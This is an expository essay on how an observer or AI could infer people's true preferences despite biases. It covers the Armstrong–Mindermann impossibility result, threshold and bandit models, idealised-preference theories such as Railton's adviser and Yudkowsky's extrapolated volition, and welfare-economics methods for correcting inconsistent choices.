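This agreement is useful to a designer, because few users will object to an assumption that nearly everyone makes. It is weaker evidence that the assumption is true, since people may agree only because they all interpret others by imagining themselves in their place. People also tend to disagree about difficult cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's lottery problem and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite Joan Miller, who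 found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The people who judged Evans and colleagues' doughnut buyer were almost evenly split.

A designer could instead label a few examples of biases and preferences and let a learning program work out the rest. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of this idea. In the optimistic version, the labels give the program a rough idea of what a bias is, and it can then learn more from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the labels, a paper about anchoring would be just another piece of human behaviour to the program. It might predict every word of the paper and still treat it like a dishonest politician's speech, as something a person had reasons to say rather than as information about bias.

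In the pessimistic version, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. The brain reuses the same mechanisms for different purposes, so that moral ideas about purity, for example, draw on disgust. The program would then identify biases as we do in cases similar to the labelled examples but make mistakes in less similar ones. Armstrong argues that a more intelligent program wouldn't solve this, just as even an ideal learner can't sort images correctly if it has too few labels to resolve the ambiguous ones.

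Language models have since learned from much of that literature, and the results offer some support for the optimistic version. The model that Horter and colleagues used as a judge recognised most of the biases they tested. But they needed labelled examples to correct it where it reversed the direction of a bias, which is a practical case of the reversed-sign problem. Labels can make a normative assumption easy to state and accept, but someone still has to choose the labels.

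Even what people say about their choices reveals their preferences only under further assumptions. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. Concluding that they prefer the sword assumes that expressions of regret are truthful, and that assumption still doesn't rule out a perverse planner, such as a person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it and bungles the lie every time.

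Actions can help here. If the person also tries to get the sword, a perverse explanation only works if their planner works properly for getting things and backwards for talking about them. A preference for simplicity now counts against that explanation, especially if the pattern repeats, though it couldn't do so without a normative assumption.

The assumption about regret is not quite true. People hide their disappointment from a formal relative who has just given them a present, and some people regret almost everything they do. A designer who adds exceptions for politeness has to specify when people are being polite, which brings back much of the original complexity.

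A reader replying to Armstrong's essay suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The reader assumes that a person has the same preferences in both cases, so any difference must come from bias. But the difference doesn't show which side is biased, as with the viewer's evening and morning choices. The reader accepts that an observer would still need some labels but hopes that it would need fewer, which seems reasonable.

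### Assuming enough to find the answer

Strong assumptions can identify preferences exactly. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If a patient has probability q of having a heart attack, then

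expected cost of treating = (1 − q)c

expected cost of not treating = q(1 − c)

Treating has the lower expected loss when q is greater than c, so an observer can find c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. A doctor who treats from 20 per cent upwards has c = 0.2 and considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The number of decisions the observer needs depends on how many patients fall near the doctor's threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula gives 74 decisions to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If every diagnosis were certain, no amount of data would reveal c, because doctors with different values of c would all treat the same patients.

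The method also works for some imperfect doctors. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them. An observer who knows this can still find c. An observer who doesn't know which information the doctor uses needs to see more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, no amount of data can determine c exactly.

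This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume a great deal about the planner. Their observer knows the true distribution of patients and heart attacks, and their doctor picks the best rule given the information the doctor uses. A doctor who mentally doubles every low probability could also treat patients from a true probability of 20 per cent upwards, while believing the figure is 40 per cent. This doctor's real c is 0.4, so a missed heart attack is only one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who assumes the doctor is using the best rule will infer a c of 0.2, and will become more confident in that value as it sees more decisions.

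Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume instead that a person's mistakes fade with experience. Their example is someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers most. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. If the observer also assumes that the person chooses in a noisily rational way, using estimates that approach the truth, it can recover how strong the preferences are. But assuming that the lifelong smoker's mistakes fade comes close to assuming that the smoker likes smoking.

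### Watching and intervening

Biechy and colleagues consider a bias that doesn't fade, because it distorts the experience a person learns from. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options that each succeed or fail. The user follows a standard learning rule called Thompson sampling. For each option, the user draws a random guess about its success rate from their current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest guess. An observer sees the picks but not the outcomes.

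In the simplest case, the distortion is fixed. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with true success rate m then seems to succeed at the rate

um + v(1 − m)

A user is choosing between two restaurants, one where 60 per cent of meals are good and another where 20 per cent are. If a good meal seems good to the user with probability u = 0.3 and a bad meal seems good with probability v = 0.8, the better restaurant will seem good 50 per cent of the time and the worse one 70 per cent, so the user will come to favour the worse one. An unbiased user would behave the same way if the restaurants really were good 50 and 70 per cent of the time. An agent should recommend switching restaurants to the biased user but not to the unbiased one.

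Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the two users start with the same beliefs, every sequence of choices is equally probable for both. An observer who begins by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of bias will still think so after any number of choices. In simulations, standard classifiers and the best possible decision rule were right about half the time, as the theorem implies. The theorem doesn't cover an observer who also sees the outcomes. In the restaurant example, independent reviews of the food could reveal the difference.

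Confirmation bias works differently, because the distortion grows as the user becomes more confident. In the researchers' model, a user always recognises a success, but becomes rapidly less likely to recognise a failure as their opinion of the option improves. The user can get stuck with a bad option forever, because each failure they mistake for a success makes them more confident and less likely to notice the next failure.

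An observer can exploit this by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures can tell the two users apart to any desired accuracy, provided the user is already confident enough and the bias is strong enough for that accuracy. In their main simulation, the guarantee required 260 rounds, but 16 were enough for 95 per cent accuracy when the observer also forced the user to pick the option. When the observer waited for the user to pick it, the test took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced about ten forced failures on average.

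The simulated bias was extreme. With the researchers' settings, the user at first notices only about 3 failures in 10,000. With a weaker bias, where the user at first notices about one failure in nine, the test that waited for the user's own picks didn't reach the target within 600 rounds, but the version with forced picks still reached it in about 24.

The results leave some combinations open.

| | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
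|---|---|---|
| Watching choices only | Can't reveal the bias, however long the observer watches | Unknown |
| Forcing failures | No information if the user never mistakes a failure for a success; otherwise no proved guarantee | Reveals the bias if it is strong and the user is already confident |

When v = 0, forced failures provide no information about a fixed distortion, because both users see every failure as a failure. The user's bias is to overlook successes, and the test doesn't produce any.

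Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users, and they caution that real people also have habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk. Intervention doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, including those where someone has rigged the outcomes. The test works because it considers only two kinds of user and assumes that both want only successes. A customer who keeps returning to a failing restaurant out of loyalty to its owner would look the same as one who hasn't noticed that the food is bad.

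## Defining idealised preferences by a better-informed self

A person's behaviour can't supply the standard for judging some of that behaviour mistaken, so many philosophers look for the standard in the person's idealised preferences. Under each definition, including Harsanyi's definition of true preferences, these are in effect what the person would want if something about the person were changed. Philosophers disagree about what to change and about whether the change would lead to a single result.

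### Why idealise

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay that compares philosophical theories with a proposal for AI, gives the example of someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing that it is water. Suppose that water is worth 10 to the drinker and bleach −1,000, and that p is the probability that the glass holds bleach. Then

value of drinking = 10(1 − p) − 1,000p

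A drinker who believes p is 0.001 calculates an expected value of about 9 and drinks. The true p is 1, which makes the expected value −1,000. An agent that knows this can correct the choice by replacing the drinker's estimate of p and leaving their values unchanged.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes the same point with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A only because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him. Actual desires can also omit things a person would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. An agent that served only this person's existing desires would never suggest pineapple.

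*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists eight kinds of error that idealising might correct, and finds that only one is straightforwardly a mistake about how to get what one wants. In that case, Alfred tries to make his puppy happy, not knowing that it is a robot that feels nothing. In another case, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the same money, given to a malaria charity, would on average save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give the money away. Denny has no false belief for an agent to correct, so idealising him means changing how much he cares about something he already knows, which needs a different justification.

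### Three procedures

Richard Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. It starts with a person's actual desires, confronts them repeatedly and vividly with the relevant facts, and keeps the ones that survive. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's rough description, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". A smoker would have to dwell on lung disease, the cost of the habit and the pleasure of a cigarette. If the desire to smoke then faded, Brandt would call it irrational. But a nicotine craving might not respond to facts, however vivid, and if it survived it would count as rational.

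Peter Railton imagines a version of a person who has full and vivid knowledge of the actual person and their circumstances, and who makes no errors of reasoning. In *Moral Realism* (1986) and a companion paper from the same year, he argues that a person's good depends on what this informed version would want the actual one to want. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this family "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

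Railton's indirect wording matters because a person's fully informed self may have different tastes from the person. Suppose Ben loves musicals and is buying a concert ticket. His fully informed self knows every kind of music, finds musicals dull, and would rather hear a string quartet. If Ben's good were whatever that self wanted for itself, an agent would buy him a ticket for the quartet and he would have a boring evening. Railton instead asks what the informed self would want Ben to want. The informed self knows that Ben, as he is, will enjoy the musical, so it recommends the musical.

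Asking the informed self for advice also allows for needs that only the actual person has. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that someone going to the cinema has to look up the times, while their informed self already knows them. Similarly, a clear-headed version of the smoker might have no craving and no use for nicotine patches, yet still want the actual smoker to use them.

The procedure assumes that the adviser cares about the person, but Railton's conditions cover knowledge and reasoning, which don't guarantee goodwill. One reader of the essay objects that an idealised self might pursue its own interests, or decide that the original isn't the same person. Ben's adviser might want him to suffer through quartets until he shared its taste.

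Yudkowsky wrote his version for an AI far more capable than people, while working at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The AI would work out what everyone alive would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The output would be whatever these extrapolated people broadly agreed on. Yudkowsky planned to ask them first what kind of AI, if any, they would want, so the answer could be a completely different design or an instruction to shut down.

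Extrapolating people's wishes about their own character goes beyond supplying information. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts others but really because Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants. This method removes Fred's malice because Fred himself rejects it, so it would not remove the malice of a sadist who is happy to be one. Opposition from everyone else might still defeat the sadist's wish when the AI combines people's extrapolated wishes.

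Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can foresee.
- Muddle is how far a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

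Great distance should count more heavily against doing something new than against refraining from harm. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop and call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

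### Whether desires need correcting

Brandt and Railton both hold that things are good for a person because of what that person desires, a view called subjectivism. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a subjectivist should correct people's desires. He compares the correction to putting a new battery in a watch, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can track it more closely. If the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery would improve nothing. Likewise, if desires make things good, there seems to be no independent fact for better-informed desires to track. Idealised desires may give more plausible answers, but Enoch thinks a theory needs a further reason for using them.

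Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is not, in one sense, a desire for the thing itself. For example, a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is quite different from the one she would have. With better information, she would know what the marriage would really be like, and her desires can still determine whether such a marriage is good for her.

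Sobel compares this to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. They can justify these steps without knowing which flavour ought to win, because the steps only ensure that the taster experiences each flavour accurately.

Enoch also argues that subjectivists have a natural reason to start from actual desires, because they want a person's good to be connected to the person as they are. Sobel finds nothing alien about a desire someone would have after learning more. Travellers ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the answer might create a new desire. He adds that people can feel alienated from their actual desires, as many smokers do from their cravings.

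Sobel's reply is convincing when idealising means adding information about what an option is like. It may also cover Denny, if picturing the lives he could save is part of understanding what the donation would do. But it doesn't justify requiring an idealised self to be calm, consistent or kind, unless those qualities help the person see the options accurately. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it doesn't provide an accurate forecast. Changing Fred's character therefore needs a different defence, such as Fred's own wish to change. Some philosophers deny that a theory of welfare has to idealise at all, and *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as one of them.

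*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* argues that a philosopher's definition has to give the right answer in every case, while an AI only needs a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for someone. Enoch would have no objection to idealising for that purpose, since it would be like changing the watch's battery. But there would have to be something for the procedure to be accurate about, and the essay doesn't say what that is. Yudkowsky's original proposal doesn't clearly fit this reading either, since he wrote that he would take the reply he would give under his idealised conditions and "call it the right answer".

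### One mind and every possible life

If the purpose of idealising is to give someone an accurate view of their options, it matters whether anyone could have such a view. Sobel says that he, Rosati, Loeb and David Velleman all doubted this in earlier papers. His own example was a first kiss. To compare every first kiss a person might have, an adviser would need to know what each one is like for someone who has never kissed anybody, but after the first, the adviser has already kissed somebody.

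The difficulty grows when the options are whole lives. Sobel argued in 1994 that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another as its owner would. A monk and a gambler, for example, might each be unable to experience the other's life as the other does. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes the solution that Sobel considered most plausible, in which the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

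Sobel thought this would fail too. Remembering life as a monk along with a thousand other lives may be nothing like being a monk, so the adviser may still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser, used to a far richer existence, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might think about living with severe brain damage.

The essay proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting points and along different paths. These versions would vote and trade with one another over what the actual person should do. None of them would need to live every life or lose any memories.

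But no member of the parliament could compare all the lives, because none would have experienced them all. The essay admits this, and adds that if most paths led to madness, most randomly selected members would be mad. The result would also depend on the voting rules. A parliament avoids the need for one enormous mind, but someone still has to decide who sits in it and how much weight to give strong preferences.

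In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky suggests judging possible lives by the person's current values. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that future enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin. He also responds to the worry about advisers who wish people dead. People feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so an adviser used to perfection may see an ordinary life as a huge loss. Yudkowsky would have the AI remove this dependence on a starting point, because it already makes people's choices inconsistent. The adviser would then recognise that improvements feel like gains to the person receiving them.

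Judging by current values seems right for heroin, but it is less convincing when the new values are respectable. Voorhoeve imagines an artist who could become a successful banker and would come to share a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores each life, together with the values that go with it, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The artist gives the banker's life 0.3 by his present values, but would give it 1 once he was a banker. Voorhoeve assumes ideal deliberation in both cases, so neither score involves false information or faulty reasoning. An agent that uses the 0.3 ignores how the banker will see his own life, while one that uses the 1 ignores the artist's wish not to become that sort of person.

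### When the order of learning matters

Two versions of a person might learn the same things and still want different things. Suppose Clara's concern for other people is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each book she reads moves it halfway towards the book's outlook. She has an egoist's novel, with an outlook of 0, and an aid worker's memoir, with an outlook of 1.

| Order | After the first book | After both books |
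|---|---|---|
| Novel, then memoir | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Memoir, then novel | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies probabilities, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But it describes how someone should revise their beliefs about facts, and people's tastes and loyalties needn't change in the same way. An agent could average Clara's two results, but that gives 0.5, where she started, so the reading would have been pointless.

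How someone presents the facts may matter as much as the order. Velleman made this point against Brandt, whose procedure relies on vivid representation. Denny could learn about malaria from a table of deaths, a photograph or a week in a clinic, and about the piano from a week of playing it. Each would inform him accurately, but he might donate after one and buy the piano after another. Making every experience as vivid as possible doesn't settle how to weigh the week in the clinic against the week at the piano.

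Carlsmith asks whether an altruist's idealised self should read a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, so full information seems to include it. The altruist may regard it as brainwashing before reading it, but will regard it as a revelation afterwards. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the same method would have worked for any message, as hypnosis might. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel might also not count as brainwashing under this test, because it works only through its content.

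Perhaps the person's own attitudes could decide which idealisation procedure to use. Yudkowsky's proposal does this by extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would wish. Carlsmith raises three problems for using the attitudes people have now. People may be torn between procedures, it's unclear why their views about procedures should outrank everything else they care about, and they could never be wrong about which procedure is right. Using the attitudes of their idealised selves is circular, since someone must already have chosen a way to idealise them. It's also too easy for a procedure to pass the test of being approved by the self it produces. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led to that love.

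Yudkowsky accepts that programmers have to write the first version, and that different first versions may lead to different stable results. He is content with this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. That's a sensible practical attitude, but he is judging the results by a standard of niceness that the procedure was meant to determine.

Carlsmith thinks this disagreement among ideal selves may be tolerable. They might converge after enough reflection. Even if they don't, hardly any of them will want to spend their lives eating bricks, so an actual person can learn something from what they agree on. Where they disagree, he thinks the person has to choose which to listen to, and that this choice partly creates the person's values. When a friend was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could simply reject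 that self's authority.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to describe a similar kind of choice. Someone deciding between medicine and philosophy may find neither career better, yet not regard them as equal, since a small rise in a doctor's salary wouldn't settle the choice. Chang thinks such a person can commit to one career and so give themselves a new reason to prefer it. An observer will have trouble noticing this, because someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it. An agent that predicts the choice and acts on that prediction may therefore take away the decision that would have created the preference.

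### What an agent would have to compute

Yudkowsky's later comment describes the basic computation. The AI builds an accurate model of how a person makes decisions, separates the person's values from their beliefs, replaces the beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again. For the drinker, this means changing p but keeping 10 and −1,000 the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows why it is difficult to separate values from beliefs. A person who picks up the glass of bleach might value water and think the glass holds water, or might value bleach and know what is in the glass. Both explanations predict the same action, but they imply opposite actions once the AI corrects any false beliefs. Yudkowsky's original proposal gives the AI a complete readout of the brain, which would help, but the AI would still have to interpret it. He acknowledges in his comment that a model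 of real decisions would be very messy, and that extracting consistent values from it is not a trivial problem.

The three procedures need different data and leave different things open.

| Procedure | What an agent would need | What the designer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | The relevant facts, and a prediction of how each desire would respond to repeated exposure | Which facts are relevant, how to present them, in what order, and when to stop |
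| Railton's adviser | A full account of the person's situation, and a prediction of what an informed version would want for them | How one mind could hold the information, why it would care about the actual person, and which adviser to believe if several disagree |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | Detailed models of everyone alive, and predictions of how they would change one another | How to extrapolate each person, how to combine the results, and how far to go |

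Brandt's procedure is the least demanding, and an agent could try part of it on a real person. It could show a willing smoker accurate information over several months and see whether the desire to smoke weakened. That would test only the smoker's response to one presentation of the facts, which is far from the ideal. Nobody can run Railton's procedure or Yudkowsky's on a real person, so an agent would have to rely on simulation.

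Yudkowsky called the central computation "something complicated" and left most of it for later work. In the same essay, he first proposed that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, but then decided that such rules might not belong in the starting procedure, since they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt. According to an online discussion titled *CEV*, people's wishes diverge more the further an AI extrapolates them, so it might be better to combine them before extrapolating, rather than after.

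A good model of a person might also fail to grow wiser. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that Yudkowsky's proposal lacks a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise. A model trained on the smoker's messages might imitate the smoker perfectly. But it might produce only similar messages when run for ten simulated years, without the reflection that a real person would do in that time. Its designer could then mistake a long imitation of the smoker's present views for the smoker's considered views.

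### Experiences the person has never had

Even an excellent model of someone's present values may not predict how they would value an experience unlike any they have had. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some choices transformative because people learn what the resulting experience is like by having it, and it may also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. Villiger argues that AI could not predict the value of such an experience, even if it drew correct conclusions from all the available data.

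An agent could try to learn what parenthood would be worth to Ben from people who are already parents. But utility scales, like Fahrenheit and Celsius, have an arbitrary zero and unit. Converting between the temperature scales requires two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Converting a stranger's utility from parenthood into Ben's would require two outcomes whose utilities the agent could match between them, and Villiger thinks no such pair exists. Asking parents to rate the experience from 1 to 7 is easier, but people may use the scale differently, and how much they like something is only part of its value to them. Choices are no better as evidence, because people who choose to become parents don't yet know what it will be worth to them.

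Bioethicists have proposed a more personal system for patients who can no longer make medical decisions. It would predict a patient's preferences from their emails and social media posts as well as from data on similar people. Villiger considers using such a system to predict how someone would value being a parent. It might find that Ben watches a lot of baby videos, but it would need data about other people to link those videos to happiness as a parent. It could instead learn from Ben's own past that he tends to enjoy things he has written about warmly, but none of those things was parenthood.

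Villiger shows by argument, without reporting an experiment, that the prediction has to rest on a generalisation. But generalisations can be accurate. Doctors predict how a patient will respond to a new drug from other patients' responses, and travellers choose restaurants on local advice. The research on strangers' reactions that Chen and colleagues cite also supports this. If similar people's experience predicted Ben's satisfaction well, he would have good reason to take the prediction seriously, even though the values behind it weren't originally his.

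Villiger also considers a digital twin, a language model trained on Ben's personal data and then altered to simulate Ben as a father. Ben could talk to it to get to know the person he might become. Villiger doubts that this would work better than talking to a real father who used to be much like Ben, because the twin would only imitate someone who has had a child. That doubt seems fair for now, though a study could test it by asking new parents which conversation had prepared them better.

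Accurate predictions would still not settle the choice. A system might correctly predict that Ben would be glad to have become a father, but fatherhood would have changed his values by then. Ben may now care more about the travelling he would have to give up. Villiger points out that how much weight to give present and future preferences is a normative question.

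## Correcting inconsistent choices in welfare economics

Welfare economists face a similar problem with much smaller choices than parenthood. In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug as a gift, then said at which of the same prices they would sell it. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, so both groups had the same options. Yet the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12, and the sellers at $7.12.

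The usual explanation is that people feel the loss of a mug more keenly than the gain of one, which is hardly a good reason to value the mug at more than twice as much. But as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In their similar example, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of ordering has no bearing on what they should eat next week, but knowing that doesn't help us decide whether to send the apple or the Mars bar.

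Some inconsistent choices are easier to judge. Energy companies sell households an identical product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues call this a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by the size of the bill, whatever the customer thinks of them. Choices involving mugs and apples have no such ranking that is independent of the person's preferences.

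### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known attempt to define an improvement in such cases. They recommend nudges, which steer people by changing how options appear while leaving every option open. In their view, a nudge meant to help people should make them better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) explains that the goal is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of it.

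Thaler and Sunstein's main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominently placed. The director has to decide whether to put the fruit or the cake there. They argue that an opponent of paternalism could not coherently tell her to give customers what they would choose on their own, because the customers have no settled preference apart from the display, and some food has to go in front. They conclude that her only reasonable course is to arrange the food as she thinks best for the customers.

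But if the customers have no settled preference, it's hard to see how the director could make them better off by their own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to idealised preferences. They argue that people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, so the director should aim for what customers would choose under those conditions. This helps her only if ideal customers would choose the same food wherever it was displayed. If the display influenced their choices too, either arrangement would meet the standard. Infante and colleagues object that Thaler and Sunstein rely on this stability without defending it.

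The standard also leaves open whether people's judgements before or after the nudge should count, a question Sunstein raises. The philosopher Pettigrew takes up a worry that Sunstein raised with L. A. Paul about transformative choices. If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change.

### Keeping the rankings that hold everywhere

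The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious procedure. They separate a person's options from "ancillary conditions", such as the position of the food or the wording of the question, which may affect the choice but are treated by the planner as irrelevant to its merits. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Where the choice changes with the conditions, they leave the ranking undecided.

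Imagine a student who would behave like the median chooser in one setting and the median seller in the other. (Each real student answered only one version of the question.)

| Offer for the mug | When choosing | When selling | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug is better |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | Undecided |
| $8 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | Money is better |

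So an agent shopping for this student should buy the mug at $2 but not at $8. At $5, the procedure doesn't determine whether the agent should buy it. That seems to reflect the evidence accurately, though Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful".

To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow the planner to discard choices that someone made while unable to attend to information, process it properly or carry out their intentions. But it is hard to decide which choices those are. The viewer's morning choices favor sleep and their evening choices favor the episode, so the planner's recommendation depends on which set the planner discards.

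*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) describes a narrower test that Bernheim offered later. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with information they had, and would have chosen differently without that error. A customer who reads two energy tariffs and mixes them up has made a mistake by this test. A student who asks $7.12 for a mug probably hasn't, because the student knows what the mug is. The smoker's purchases probably aren't mistakes either, since a smoker can know everything printed on the packet and still buy it. If the smoker never picks gum when cigarettes are available, the procedure ranks cigarettes above gum.

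Random slips are another difficulty. If unambiguously choosing tea over coffee means never choosing coffee when tea is available, someone who orders tea 95 times in 100 and coffee the other five has not done so. To treat the five coffees as slips, an observer must assume something about how often people slip, and so needs an observation model again.

### Subtracting known biases

A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't always leave the options unranked, because withholding treatment is also a decision. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a way to infer a ranking from what the patient said earlier. They assume that the doctor ought to follow expected utility theory, but they interpret the patient's statements using prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under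 risk. Prospect theory includes loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and probability weighting, which means overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones.

Suppose the patient has severe arthritis and once said that living with it was exactly as good as a treatment with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. Doctors call this kind of question a standard gamble. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, expected utility theory values the arthritis at

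0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Prospect theory measures outcomes from a reference point. If the patient's reference point is life with arthritis, which has utility u, then full health is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. Saying that the two options are equally good then means

w⁺(0.9) × (1 − u) = 2.25 × w⁻(0.1) × u

The number 2.25 is a standard estimate of loss aversion, and w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that people give to the probabilities of gains and losses. A common formula for them is

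w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This makes w⁺(0.9) = 0.712 and w⁻(0.1) = 0.170, so

u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65

Correcting for either bias alone would give about 0.8. If the available treatment had an 80 per cent chance of success, a doctor using the uncorrected figure of 0.90 would not treat the patient, but a doctor using the corrected figure of 0.65 would.

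The answer depends on the reference point, which nobody observes. *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) compares three possible reference points, which give the following values for this patient.

| How the patient sees the gamble | Utility of life with arthritis |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 |
| Arthritis and death are both losses from full health | 0.83 |
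| Arthritis and full health are both gains over death | 0.71 |
| Full health is a gain over arthritis, and death is a loss | 0.65 |

Van Osch and colleagues had 45 healthy people value six states of arthritis using standard gambles and time trade-offs, in which people say how many years in good health would be as good as the rest of their life with the illness. The correction that treats every outcome as a gain brought the gamble values closest to the time trade-off answers. The researchers nonetheless favour the last correction in the table, which gave the lowest values, partly because they had told people to imagine the illness as their current condition, which makes it the natural reference point. They also argue that the time trade-off answers are too high.

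They may be right, but they chose the correction on theoretical grounds, even though another correction agreed better with the second set of answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their experiment, where the correction removed the discrepancy between two ways of measuring the same utilities. This shows that the method can make people's answers consistent, but not that the consistent answers are what people want, since two figures can agree and both be wrong.

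The correction also uses an average from other people. A patient who weights probabilities in the standard way but has no loss aversion would value the arthritis at 0.81, but the formula would still give 0.65. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the method only where nobody can go back to the patient and resolve the biases in conversation. They also admit, according to Infante and colleagues, that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

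Li, Li and Wakker (2013), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, extend the method in a thought experiment. An unconscious patient has impaired vision. A treatment available only now has a 90 per cent chance of restoring perfect vision and a 10 per cent chance of causing blindness. The patient's earlier answer to a standard gamble put the value of the impaired vision at 0.91, and the doctor knows nothing else about what the patient wants. Uncorrected, 0.91 narrowly favours doing nothing. Li and colleagues would treat the patient anyway, because earlier research suggests that standard gambles produce values that are too high. With the numbers used above, the correction would reduce 0.91 to about 0.67.

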